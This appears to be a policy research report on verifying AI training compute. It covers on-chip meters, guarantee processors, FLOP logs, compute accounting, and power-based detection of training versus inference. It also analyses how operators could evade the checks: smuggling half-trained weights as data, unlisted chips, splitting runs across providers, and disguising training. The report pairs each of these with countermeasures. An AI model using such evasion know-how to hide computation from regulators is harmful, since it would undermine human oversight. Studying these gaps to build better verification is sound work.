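Each block has an allowance, which starts at zero when the chip is switched on. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to a licensing authority. The authority returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number. After checking the signature, the block increases its allowance. It then subtracts one for every operation it carries out, and stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

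As the sample multiplication runs, its data passes through many blocks at once, and all their allowances fall. If 10,000 blocks shared the 69 billion multiply-and-add steps equally, each would subtract about 6.9 million from its allowance. But a block that directs data would count packets instead of arithmetic steps. A verifier would need to know how many packets a typical operation involves on each type of chip.

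The basic design does not report these subtractions. The authority knows only how much allowance it has issued, which gives an upper limit on use. Actual use could be well below the limit, because a chip loses its remaining allowance whenever it loses power. Petrie suggests that a later version could produce a signed log of the computations each block allowed.

A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the arithmetic circuits next to them. Ansari considers this redundancy the design's main strength. The main weakness, in Ansari's view, is that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface with no single barrier around them.

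The blocks would miss any computation that avoided them, so Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to confirm that every data path passes through several blocks. A packet count would also leave the number format unknown. A design mistake in the blocks could stop legitimate work on every chip that contained them.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

A guarantee processor is a small separate processor that monitors an AI chip and shares a sealed enclosure with it. *Part II* of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends placing the guarantee processor on the path of all data into and out of the chip, an arrangement called an interlock.

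In the sample multiplication, the two matrices and the instructions to multiply them would arrive through the guarantee processor, which could record both. The AI chip would then do the arithmetic, which the guarantee processor could not observe directly. To count the operations, the guarantee processor would have to read the chip's performance counters, estimate the number from the chip's power draw, or calculate it from the instructions.

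The chip's instructions can give a very precise count because they contain the dimensions of the matrices, which determine the number of operations (2 × 4,096³). For one family of Nvidia's multiplication programs, Pedersen and colleagues could also predict the padding, because the program's name includes the tile sizes. Their predictions matched the profiler's count to within 1,000 operations. The guarantee processor could then recalculate a random part of the answer to check that the chip had followed its instructions. Recalculating one row takes 34 million operations, or 1/4,096 of the whole multiplication. The guarantee processor would then add the count to its log, which could accompany the result to other chips.

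This design may not need a new processor. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia's GPUs already contain 10 to 40 small control processors, some of which have full access to the rest of the GPU. They also consider the network card a strong candidate. It connects the GPU to other servers and can run its own programs and read the GPU's memory. Data-centre owners can also replace it with another company's card.

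But a network card handles only some of the traffic. An H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, compared with 128 over the PCIe connection that leads to the wider network. If the matrices and the result stayed on GPUs within one server, no data from the sample multiplication would need to pass through the card. The card would have to read the GPU's memory or counters to count the multiplication, and any errors in the counters would carry over into the card's total.

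The enclosure is also hard to engineer, because it has to release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without leaving openings for an attacker's tools. Engineers could probably design an enclosure for a whole server or rack sooner than one for a single chip. But a larger enclosure is more likely to contain a part that fails, and replacing that part would mean breaking the seal.

Ansari regards the effect on performance as an open question, since every transfer would have to wait for the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne give a rough estimate for encryption alone, which would stop anyone from reading or changing data between enclosures. They estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all traffic between the chip and its main memory about 11%. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce this overhead.

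### Four ways to install a meter

A meter could be part of a new chip, an addition to an existing server, a firmware update or ordinary software. The options that are faster to deploy generally offer less protection. The table combines Petrie and Aarne's comparison with Petrie's earlier estimate for firmware.

| Version | Delay | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated into the chip or its circuit board | 1 to 4 years to add to leading designs; 3.7 to 7.9 years in all before metered chips displace older ones in frontier AI | Strongest, with the best access to the chip's data |
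| Retrofitted, for example as a replacement network card | Shorter, with less need for the chip maker's help | Easier to disconnect from the chip, so it needs a secure enclosure |
| Firmware update | About 12 months | Resists changes to the code, but is open to physical attack |
| Software on the server's main processor | Shortest | Can help to prove what ran, but cannot prevent the owner from running something else |

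Firmware is harder to replace than software because many chips run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. An attacker with physical access can sometimes get around this by disturbing the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature. The signature requirement also prevents outsiders from installing a firmware meter without the manufacturer's cooperation.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a basic firmware meter would take about three months to develop and a more robust one about six, with deployment possible within a year. For comparison, Petrie pointed to the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. A clock-cycle meter does not have to recognise a particular kind of work, as those limits did. Petrie acknowledged that the estimates were rough because the details of chip designs are not public.

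The software version would use a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor meant to keep the code and data inside it safe from the machine's owner. Petrie and Aarne say the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were already working on such records of training in 2025. They think software could be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it.

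### Lead times and prototypes

New hardware takes years to matter, even after it goes on sale, because older chips keep working. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. If the companies began in January 2027, the chips would reach that point between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Petrie and Aarne's timeline for integrated hardware would end between late 2030 and late 2034. They assume that the world's AI computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. If growth slowed, older chips would remain important for longer.

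In April 2026, Ansari listed on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research and development, and cited an assessment that no functional prototypes existed. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype related to the guarantee processor, but it measures power in detail from outside the chip and does not count operations within it.

Nvidia already uses the counting method of Pedersen and colleagues across large fleets of GPUs. Pedersen and colleagues followed one training effort on 6,144 GB200 GPUs for 711 hours, and the average utilisation they measured for its 174 jobs had a correlation of 0.977 with the figures from the training software. The method still lacks protection against an owner who wants a false reading. To verify international agreements, Ansari suggests using enclosed guarantee processors rather than adapted counters.

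## From chip totals to a declared training run

A chip's total does not show which model the work went into, and training a large model takes thousands of chips, many of which do other jobs in the same year. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a developer with its own data centre who claims that 80% of the computing there is inference and 20% is training, when the whole site is training one model. A developer could also declare one long training run as several unrelated ones, each below the threshold.

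Researchers have proposed two ways to link chip totals to models. One attaches a record to the data as it moves from chip to chip, so that the finished model comes with a count of the computation used to produce it. The other starts with a site's total computing capacity, subtracts the uses that the operator declared and the verifier checked, and compares the remainder with the size of a prohibited run.

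### Receipts

The record-keeping approach relies on guarantee processors and comes from the proposal for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (flexHEG). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains how it would work for training. A new model starts as random weights. The chips use these weights and the training data to compute a long series of intermediate results, such as activations, gradients (the corrections from the backward pass) and pieces of the updated weights. Whenever a chip passes on one of these results, its guarantee processor adds a signed receipt for the computation that produced it. Anyone who traces the receipts back to the random starting weights and adds them up gets the total computation for the finished model.

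Receipts can also hide detail. A set of receipts might show that devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to some result. A guarantee processor could replace them with one receipt for the sum, then replace that with a receipt certifying only that the sum is below a limit. A regulator could then learn that training a model took fewer than 10^25 operations without learning how many chips the developer used or how it arranged them.

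Adding up the receipts overcounts the operations, because chips in a cluster send results back and forth. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another. The second chip performs 1,000 more and returns its result labeled 3,000. If the first chip kept a single running total, it would add the 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips together had performed only 3,000. In a real training run, chips exchange results at every step, and two chips that kept adding each other's totals would roughly double the count each time.

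### The FLOP log

Petrie and Aarne propose a log with a separate entry for every source of work. One bit records whether the source is another chip or outside data. For a chip, the entry holds a 16-byte identifier for the current session and a 12-byte operation count, which can reach about 8 × 10^28. For outside data, it holds the amount of data and a 32-byte hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.

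The operator first switches each chip off long enough to clear its memory. When the chip comes back on, its guarantee processor creates a new session identifier and sets the matching log entry to zero. The entry rises as the chip works. Before sending data to another chip, the guarantee processor sends its entire log. The receiving processor copies the entries for any sources missing from its own log. For sources that appear in both logs, it keeps the higher number instead of adding the two.

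The table tracks two chips, A and B, that share one result. It extends Petrie and Aarne's example by letting A keep working while B is busy.

| Event | A's log | B's log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations on the result while A performs 500 more | A: 2,500 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
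| B sends the result back to A | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

A's log now adds up to 3,500, which is the true total for the two chips. B's log adds up to 3,000, which is also correct because A's last 500 operations came too late to influence anything on B.

The log counts operations that *could* have influenced a result, including some that did not. If a chip ran safety tests in the morning and joined a training run in the afternoon without restarting, the tests would count towards the model's total. Chips in a training run exchange results so often that each one's log would soon list the entire cluster, including any unrelated work those chips had done since their last restart. The total is therefore an upper limit on the hardware operations behind the model. An operator who wants a low figure has a reason to restart chips between jobs.

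The log can come out too low in at least one way. Petrie and Aarne note that it may miss work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic data. A chip that produced only discarded samples would never appear in the model's log, although the European Commission's rules count those samples.

Long transfers need an extra rule. A guarantee processor sends the log before the data, so the chip could perform more operations during the transfer and include their results in the later part. Petrie and Aarne would have the processor add an allowance to its own count in advance and stop the transfer if the chip exceeds that allowance. Receivers keep the highest number for each source instead of summing them, so the allowance causes a fixed error that does not build up.

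The FLOP log keeps only totals, so a log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically send one another, although it would be a burden on short messages. If necessary, some chips in the network could combine the counts for a group. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log describing each operation would instead create 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, or 10 gigabytes per second for a million chips, which is faster than a solid-state drive can store it.

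### Data from outside

Most data entering a cluster, such as training text from the internet and archives or requests typed by users, has no receipts. A developer could hide the results of an earlier run among this data, and the log would start from zero even though the model was already partly trained. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering".

Half-trained weights smuggled in with the training data would add little to its size. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters fills about 800 gigabytes. The model's 12.8 trillion tokens of training text would fill roughly 51 terabytes at four bytes per token, so the weights would be less than 2% of the incoming data.

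One remedy is an audit. The guarantee processor records the hash and size of everything that comes in, and an auditor separately certifies the hashes of data that people really produced, perhaps after checking the sources of a random sample. In the example above, if the auditor drew 200 random pieces and could always recognise weights, the auditor would have about a one in twenty chance of missing them. Recognising weights may be the harder part, since a developer could disguise them. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the statistics of the data with those of ordinary text, measuring how well an existing model predicts it, and tracing samples to a public dataset or to the program that generated them. They also warn that someone could plant a hidden message in a public dataset, which an auditor might counter by accepting only datasets above a certain age.

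The other remedy is to delay the use of outside data. An auditor would certify only that a given hash already existed some time ago, and a public blockchain could do the same. If chips stopped any run at 10^26 operations and outside data had to be three months old, a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 by repeatedly reloading the weights as "new" data would need ten runs with three months between them. The waiting alone would take more than two years. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop separate clusters from secretly working together on one model, because they would have to exchange updates constantly. The guarantee processor could impose that delay itself if it had enough memory to hold the incoming data.

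Small amounts of data could enter without an audit or a delay, as long as the log kept a running total. Developers could also avoid the problem for their own saved models, because data that leaves the system can carry a signed copy of its log, which lets a cluster that loads the data later continue the count. Petrie and colleagues consider the smuggling of computation through supposed training data an open problem, but they think researchers can probably solve it.

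A more basic limitation is that receipts cover only the model they accompany, so an operator could present perfect receipts for one model and not mention another. To prove that it had trained nothing above a threshold, the operator would need receipts for every job on its chips, and the jobs would have to add up to the site's full capacity. Guarantee processors could certify that the remaining chips were idle. A weather laboratory could use the same method to show that its chips did no AI work in a given month. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting, a term they take from Baker and colleagues, who also worked out how to do it for chips without a guarantee processor.

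### What is left over

In the basic procedure, the operator keeps a register of everything its chips did, and the verifier checks the entries. The operator then has to show, as Scher and Thiergart put it, that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

A site with 20,000 H100s, each with a peak rate of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, would complete 6.2 × 10^26 operations in a year at peak. At 40% utilisation it would complete about 2.5 × 10^26, so a run of 10^25 operations would need only 4% of the site's chip-hours for the year. That is 800 chips running all year, or the whole site running for about two weeks. Even a verifier who could explain 95% of the site's chip-hours could not rule out a run large enough to cross the EU threshold.

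A secret run might take even less than 4% of the chip-hours. It would need only 2.7% at 60% utilisation, or 2% if it used 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. The required precision also depends on the size of the site and on the threshold. With 100,000 chips, a run of 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation takes 0.8% of the year's chip-hours. But a run of 10^26, the figure in California's law, would take 40% at the 20,000-chip site, which would be hard to hide in the accounts. The European Commission's 30% margin for declared figures would make this kind of subtraction useless at a large site.

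A verifier could ease the problem by taking some chips out of the calculation. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' text requests, but it could not efficiently exchange gradients with other groups, as a large training run requires. If half of the 20,000 chips were in such groups, the verifier would have to account for only the other 10,000, and a run of 10^25 operations would need 8% of their time.

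The verifier must also know that the declared work took place, since an operator could cover a secret run by declaring jobs that never ran. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a power meter alone cannot show this, and their analysis of power readings assumes that the declared computation happened. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier examine the declared model, data and code, and rerun parts of the work in a computing cluster that both sides trust. The same checks would have to catch an operator who declared one job twice. Mathematical proof of a whole training run would be stronger evidence, but according to *Training Witnesses* (2026) such proofs take a lot of computation, and some of the methods work only for tiny models. The paper's own method checks random samples of the run instead.

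### Three ways to do the subtraction

Even if every declared job is genuine, the verifier must still work out how much of the site's capacity those jobs used. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this, all of which rely on sensors outside the chips.

| Option | Total for the site | Amount that the declared work explains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Assume efficient work | Active chip-hours | Declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed MFU) |
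| B. Limit repeated work | Hardware operations, estimated from measurements such as power | Declared model operations × permitted hardware operations per model operation |
| C. Match physical patterns | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose power use or data traffic fits a declared job that the verifier has checked |

Option A uses chip-hours, the easiest quantity to measure. They are already the industry's standard unit for billing, and electricity meters on the servers' power supply could show when chips were active. Choosing the MFU is difficult. Suppose the operator of the 20,000-chip site trains honestly all year at an MFU of 40% and declares 2.5 × 10^26 model operations. If the verifier assumes that a competent operator would reach 45%, the declared work accounts for only 89% of the chip-hours. The other 11% would be enough for about 3 × 10^25 operations, so the verifier would suspect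 an honest operator of three secret runs of 10^25 operations each.

The opposite mistake is worse for the verifier. If the verifier assumes 40% and the operator secretly reaches 45%, the declared work takes 89% of the year but appears to fill all of it. The operator can then use the remaining 11% undetected. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest assuming an MFU that is high but close to what operators can achieve in practice, and offering technical help to those who fall short. They would base the estimate on results from similar jobs and on theoretical models of the cluster, but expect significant uncertainty could remain. The verifier may also need to test the chips' peak rate, because a chip maker in the operator's own country might understate it.

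Option B counts hardware operations and limits how many the operator may use for each declared model operation, so nobody has to guess how efficient the operator was. If the site in the example recomputed all its activations, its chips would execute about 3.3 × 10^26 hardware operations for the 2.5 × 10^26 declared model operations. A limit of one to one would leave 8 × 10^25 unexplained. Raising the limit to four to three would clear the honest operator, but an operator who falsely claimed recomputation could then hide the same number of operations. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require operators to stay below a fixed ratio. The strictest ratio would forbid recomputation altogether, which they say would make training substantially less efficient. Option B suits inference better, because inference has no backward pass and normally involves no recomputation.

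Estimating hardware operations from outside measurements creates another loophole, because the same reading can fit several kinds of work. In a simplified example from Baker and colleagues, one server's readings are consistent with 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and a second server's with 200 of job A or 100 of job B. An operator who performed 400 operations could declare the smaller figure for each server, 200 in total. Baker and colleagues propose rejecting any explanation of the readings if another would have got more work out of the same machines.

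In option C, the verifier records each chip's power use or data traffic over time and accepts the hours that look like a job it has already checked. This requires no efficiency estimate or operation count, but the verifier has to know in advance what the job should look like, either from running it on trusted hardware of the same type or from a model. An operator might fit the job into fewer chip-hours while keeping the same power or traffic pattern, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how practical that would be. The options can reinforce each other. For example, an operator who defeats option A by training more efficiently may change the job's power pattern enough for option C to catch it.

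Honest operators will sometimes fail these tests, so the verifier needs a way to respond to an unexplained remainder other than declaring a violation. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the site more closely, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, it could demand that the operator switch off some clusters until the question is settled.

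### Chips missing from the inventory

The subtraction covers only the chips on the verifier's list. If the operator of the 20,000-chip site had another 800 H100s in an unlisted building, they could complete a run of 10^25 operations in a year at 40% utilisation, and the declared site's accounts would still balance. Receipts have the same gap, because a model can be trained on unlisted chips without using a guarantee processor.

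An operator could also use both gaps at once. Half of a prohibited run might fit in the unexplained 2% at the declared site, and the other half on 400 unlisted chips. Baker and colleagues note that small violations can add up, and suggest setting the limit for each check at, for example, half of the overall limit.

The most obvious way to test an inventory is to compare it with sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have national authorities collect several years of records from chip makers, server manufacturers and distributors, and compare them with the clusters that owners have declared. This would reveal purchased chips that no owner had declared. The comparison depends on complete records, and smuggled chips could disappear from them after the first sale.

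Scher and Thiergart also think it is more reliable to track chips than to search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips, while a hidden data centre may be hard to find and several small ones can work together. They would establish where the chips are at some starting date and then make sure the chips stay there. Inspectors could count them and install cameras, which is possible now but requires access to the buildings. Servers around the world could also verify a chip's rough location by sending it signals and timing its replies, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. That would be less intrusive, but anyone who extracted the chip's private key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

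### Runs divided among providers

A developer can also account for every chip but split up the training run. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. The developer might start training a model with one cloud company, then take the partly trained weights to another and continue. Or it might rent from several companies at once and have the clusters exchange updates.

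Training across several sites is not suspicious in itself. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish between one organisation training across many sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, and many independent contributors training a model together. They warn that new methods that need much less communication between sites increase the risk of compute structuring.

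Cloud companies could catch some of this by pooling their records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits in which each provider adds up the computation of every job a customer ran and checks the sum against the chip-hours on the customer's bills. The providers would probably need a platform for sharing information. To limit the intrusion, regulators could apply the audits only to customers above a certain number of GPU-hours in high-risk countries.

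Seferis and Fist (2026) worked out a detection method in more detail in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs, and that these companies verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. They also assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They aim to make a secret run take three years or more, by which time they expect the model to be out of date.

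Each provider would first sort its jobs by total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that exceeds the limits for all three is classified as training, and a job that exceeds one or two is classified as "potentially training". The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold because several smaller jobs may be parts of one training run that exceeds it. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

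The method then combines each customer's suspicious jobs, adding up those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If the total operations or the combined rate is too high, an inspector takes a closer look. Seferis and Fist argue that splitting a run into consecutive pieces would not help a developer, because the pieces still have to run fast enough to finish in time. Disguising a job with fake traffic or pointless calculations would not help much either, because the developer cannot remove the operations and communication that training needs.

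Their case is weaker for clusters that work in parallel. In ordinary training, each cluster sends out an update about as large as the model after every batch of data. For a model with 400 billion 16-bit parameters, that is about 800 gigabytes. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that reduced this communication 500-fold, which at this model size would still average 1.6 gigabytes per batch, in regular bursts that a provider could recognise. They concede that the method would fail if the clusters exchanged almost nothing, for instance if a developer trained the parts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and joined them at the end. They doubted that such methods would work for the largest models, but the experiments they relied on involved models of at most a billion parameters. Developers have since trained much larger models with little communication between sites. In *Does Distributed Training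 Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) models runs above 10^25 operations on clusters too small for proposed registration rules, and recommends chip registries among the remedies.

The method also works customer by customer, so it depends on accurate identity checks. If a developer rented chips through companies with no visible connection to each other, nobody would add those companies' jobs together. The method doesn't cover developers who own their chips, unless they have to report their own use as a cloud provider would.

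Rahman and Tajdari point out that the defence depends more fundamentally on each provider's ability to classify the jobs on its own machines. If customers can disguise training as something else, they argue, the defence collapses. Seferis and Fist would presumably reply that their classification is deliberately crude and therefore hard to fool, because a large job exceeds the limits whatever it looks like.

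But crude limits flag many innocent customers. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a frontier model would take at least three years to train. For a threshold of 10^26, that limit equals the combined peak speed of about 1,070 H100s. For the EU's threshold of 10^25, it equals only about 107, which any company running a moderately popular chatbot could exceed. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few companies to be able to afford frontier training, an argument that is stronger at the higher threshold. At either threshold, an inspector following up an alarm still has to find out whether the customer was training a model or only running one.

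## What separates training from inference

An inspector with access to a customer's code could tell whether it trains a model, but a sensor records only the physical effects of the work, such as the power a chip draws, the data it reads from memory and the traffic it sends to other chips. Training and inference differ in all three, although some phases of training closely resemble phases of inference.

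| Phase | What the chips do | Power | Memory traffic | Traffic between chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training: forward pass | Turn a batch of data into predictions | High | Moderate | Parameters, if each chip stores only some of them |
| Training: backward pass | Work out how to change each parameter | High, for about twice as long | Moderate | Gradients, if the chips start sending them early |
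| Training: gradient exchange | Combine the corrections from all the chips | Falls if the chips have to wait | Low | Very heavy, across the whole run |
| Training: optimiser update | Change the parameters | Brief dip | Heavy | Little |
| Inference: prefill | Process the prompt | High, for a short time | Moderate | Within the group of chips that share the model |
| Inference: decode | Generate the reply, one token at a time | Often lower, for longer | Heavy | Within the group of chips that share the model |

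### The training cycle

The forward and backward passes consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the tensor cores busy. The training software's optimiser then updates the parameters, which takes little arithmetic. It reads the parameters and gradients from memory and writes new values back, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of this phase.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 open-weight language models during training and inference. The weight update appeared as a brief, deep dip in power, which distinguished training from inference more clearly than any other feature of the recordings.

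Training also takes more memory than inference. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The chips did most calculations with 16-bit weights but also stored a 32-bit master copy of the weights and 32-bit data for the optimiser, which inference doesn't require.

In a large cluster, the chips work on different parts of each batch and then have to combine their gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses an earlier model of data-centre power in which this cycle repeats about once a second. Computation fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% while the chips communicate. The cycle is much harder to see on one chip, which has no others to wait for. On a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, the cycle changed the reading by only a few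 watts.

In some clusters, power may drop less than it does in the model. Reflection AI's chips sent gradients in fixed-size pieces during the backward pass, so that communication overlapped with computation. Developers do this to save time, and it probably also smooths the power draw.

### Prefill and decode

During prefill, the chips process all the tokens of a prompt together and store intermediate results in a key-value cache. During decode, they read this cache to generate each new token. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory speed limits decode.

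The difference comes from how often a chip uses each parameter it fetches. To generate one token for one user (decode), it reads two bytes per 16-bit parameter and performs two operations, or one operation per byte. To process a 1,000-token prompt (prefill), it can use each parameter 1,000 times, or about 1,000 operations per byte. One laptop GPU in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) can perform about 79 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so memory bandwidth would limit its speed during decode and arithmetic throughput would limit it during prefill.

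Servers make decode more efficient by generating replies to many users at once. But each user has a separate cache, so memory speed still limits attention, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *HAWK* (2026) measured decode with 32 requests at a time and found tensor-core utilisation of only 22% during attention and 35% during one of the matrix multiplications.

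Power distinguishes prefill from decode less clearly. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prefill as a short period of high power and decode as a longer period of lower power. But moving data also takes energy. *HAWK* found that power did not closely follow computing efficiency, and *Seeing is Free* found about the same average power in both phases on two small GPUs.

Prefill is the part of inference that most resembles training, since it is a forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether operations per byte alone could identify training on an H100. Of 286 set-ups that were not training, 101 fell within training's range. Prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly, and image recognition fell within the range when the chip processed many images at once. They concluded that a classifier has to use changes in the readings over time.

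### A definition based on the update

The optimiser update is a natural dividing line between training and inference, because a model cannot learn without it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) classifies a five-second stretch of recording as training if it contains at least one complete optimiser update. The length of the stretch matters because a developer can accumulate gradients over many forward and backward passes before each update, so a short recording of training might not contain one.

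The distinction between training and inference describes what a chip is doing at a particular time. A regulator is more likely to care about a whole project, such as developing a new model, and much of that project may be inference.

### Fine-tuning with adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The chips still send the error back through the whole model, but they don't compute corrections for the original parameters. That removes about half of the backward pass, so LoRA takes roughly four operations per parameter per token instead of six.

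LoRA makes the optimiser update much smaller because it updates only the added parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this update left a shorter trace, and that LoRA mixed with inference was the hardest kind of training to detect. LoRA is easier to detect when nobody is hiding it. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on up to 64 H100s. They recorded rapid swings in power, consistent with chips alternating between computation and communication.

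A sensor that detected the weight updates in an adapter run would correctly identify the run as training. That would be enough for a regulator enforcing a ban on all training. A regulator enforcing a compute threshold would mainly need to know the size of the run, and most adapter runs are small.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning creates a bigger mismatch between what the chips do and what a regulator would want to count. The model generates attempts, which a program or another model then scores. Generating these attempts is ordinary inference, and it usually takes most of the training time.

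*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step. The paper's own tests, which included shorter replies, gave 49% to 58%. In the main reinforcement-learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took 81% of each step for a model with 8 billion parameters and 87% for one with 30 billion. That stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, about five times as many as the project's other training stages combined.

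Reflection AI ran Beam's reinforcement learning on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300s for around four weeks. For every chip that trained the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generated text, so about 80% to 84% of the chips were doing inference. This stage used roughly 7 million chip-hours. Pretraining used 3.2 million, running on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. Inference therefore accounted for more than half of the chip-hours across the two stages.

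Generation's share of operations can be quite different from its share of chips. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies the usual two operations per parameter to each generated token and six to each token used in an update. If the developer trained once on every generated token, generation would account for a quarter of the operations, even if it occupied four-fifths of the chips. Much of the difference comes from the time chips spend waiting for memory during decode. If the developer kept only one attempt in ten, as in the earlier example of synthetic data, generation's share of operations would rise to 77%.

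A sensor on one of Beam's text-generating chips would record prefill and decode, and a verifier would reasonably classify the work as inference. But a regulator adding up all the computation behind the model would probably want to include that work. By the usual formula, Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 model operations, a third of the EU threshold of 10^25. For a somewhat larger model, counting the operations on chips that only generated text could push the total over the threshold.

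A verifier with access to the network might distinguish this workload from an ordinary chatbot service by its traffic. The text-generating chips repeatedly fetch new parameters that originate on the training chips, and pause while they check them. At 16 bits per parameter, each new version of Beam would be about a terabyte. A chatbot service doesn't need to replace its model so often.

Checking whether chips fetch new parameters would not help classify most of the computation in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026). For each problem, a large model with fixed parameters generates 1,024 answers, and the system then makes 1,024 calls to a judge. The system uses the results to train a separate, smaller model, so the chips running the large model would have no new parameters to fetch.

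### Synthetic data and evaluation

Chips that only run inference may generate synthetic data for training a later model. The EU counts this inference toward the later model's training compute if the data stays private, but a chip's readings cannot show whether someone will train on the text months later.

A power meter might even classify synthetic data generation as training simply because it runs in batches. Vercellino and colleagues expect chips working through a fixed batch of prompts to draw close to their maximum power, while chips serving live users draw less on average, with larger variations. Kimpson and colleagues warn that batch inference can also repeat forward passes and data transfers in a cycle like that of training. A detector that flagged synthetic data generation on this basis could just as easily flag a company translating an archive of documents.

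Evaluation during training causes less trouble. Developers regularly pause training to test the model, and the chips then do only inference. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 64 H100s, power varied between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, particularly during evaluations, which involved generating images. A recording that covered only an evaluation could suggest inference, but a longer one would include the training updates before and after it. The sensor's classification would then match the regulator's, but their compute totals could still differ because EU providers need not count evaluations and a meter would include them.

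### Work that resembles training

A chip can also carry out every phase of training without producing a new model. An engineer testing a new cluster, for example, might run training steps and discard each update. Kimpson tested such runs with a detector that flags anything unlike declared inference. It flagged every recording window, as it did for training that kept its updates. To find out whether a new model existed, a regulator would have to compare the parameters before and after the run rather than rely on the operator's assurance that it had discarded the updates.

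Scientific computing can look similar to AI workloads because it also often uses matrix multiplication. In tests by Vercellino and colleagues, a standard linear-algebra benchmark pushed H100s to an average peak of 696 watts, just below their 700-watt limit. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method would also flag a non-AI program whose power use rose and fell in a cycle like training's.

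A regulator would presumably want to exempt a weather model, so a detector that relied on this cycle would give the wrong answer. Other signals can help. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier first separates AI from other computing, relying heavily on power draw, peak memory use and how hard the chip is working, and then looks for training.

### Does energy give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can remove the physical cost of training. Their reasoning has five steps:

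1. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.
2. Inference needs only a forward pass, so training on a token takes three times as many operations as running the model on it.
3. Operations use energy, so training also takes three times as much energy per token.
4. A model cannot learn without the backward pass and the update.
5. An operator can therefore spread out the energy use or do less training, but cannot make training use as little energy as inference on the same number of tokens.

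Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference on the same model, but a power meter measures neither tokens nor model size. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 operations. Running that model on three billion tokens takes the same number, as does running a 210-billion-parameter model on one billion. If energy is proportional to operations, all three would use the same amount. Prefill can already bring a chip close to its maximum power, so training on the same text would mainly take longer rather than triple the power reading at any given moment.

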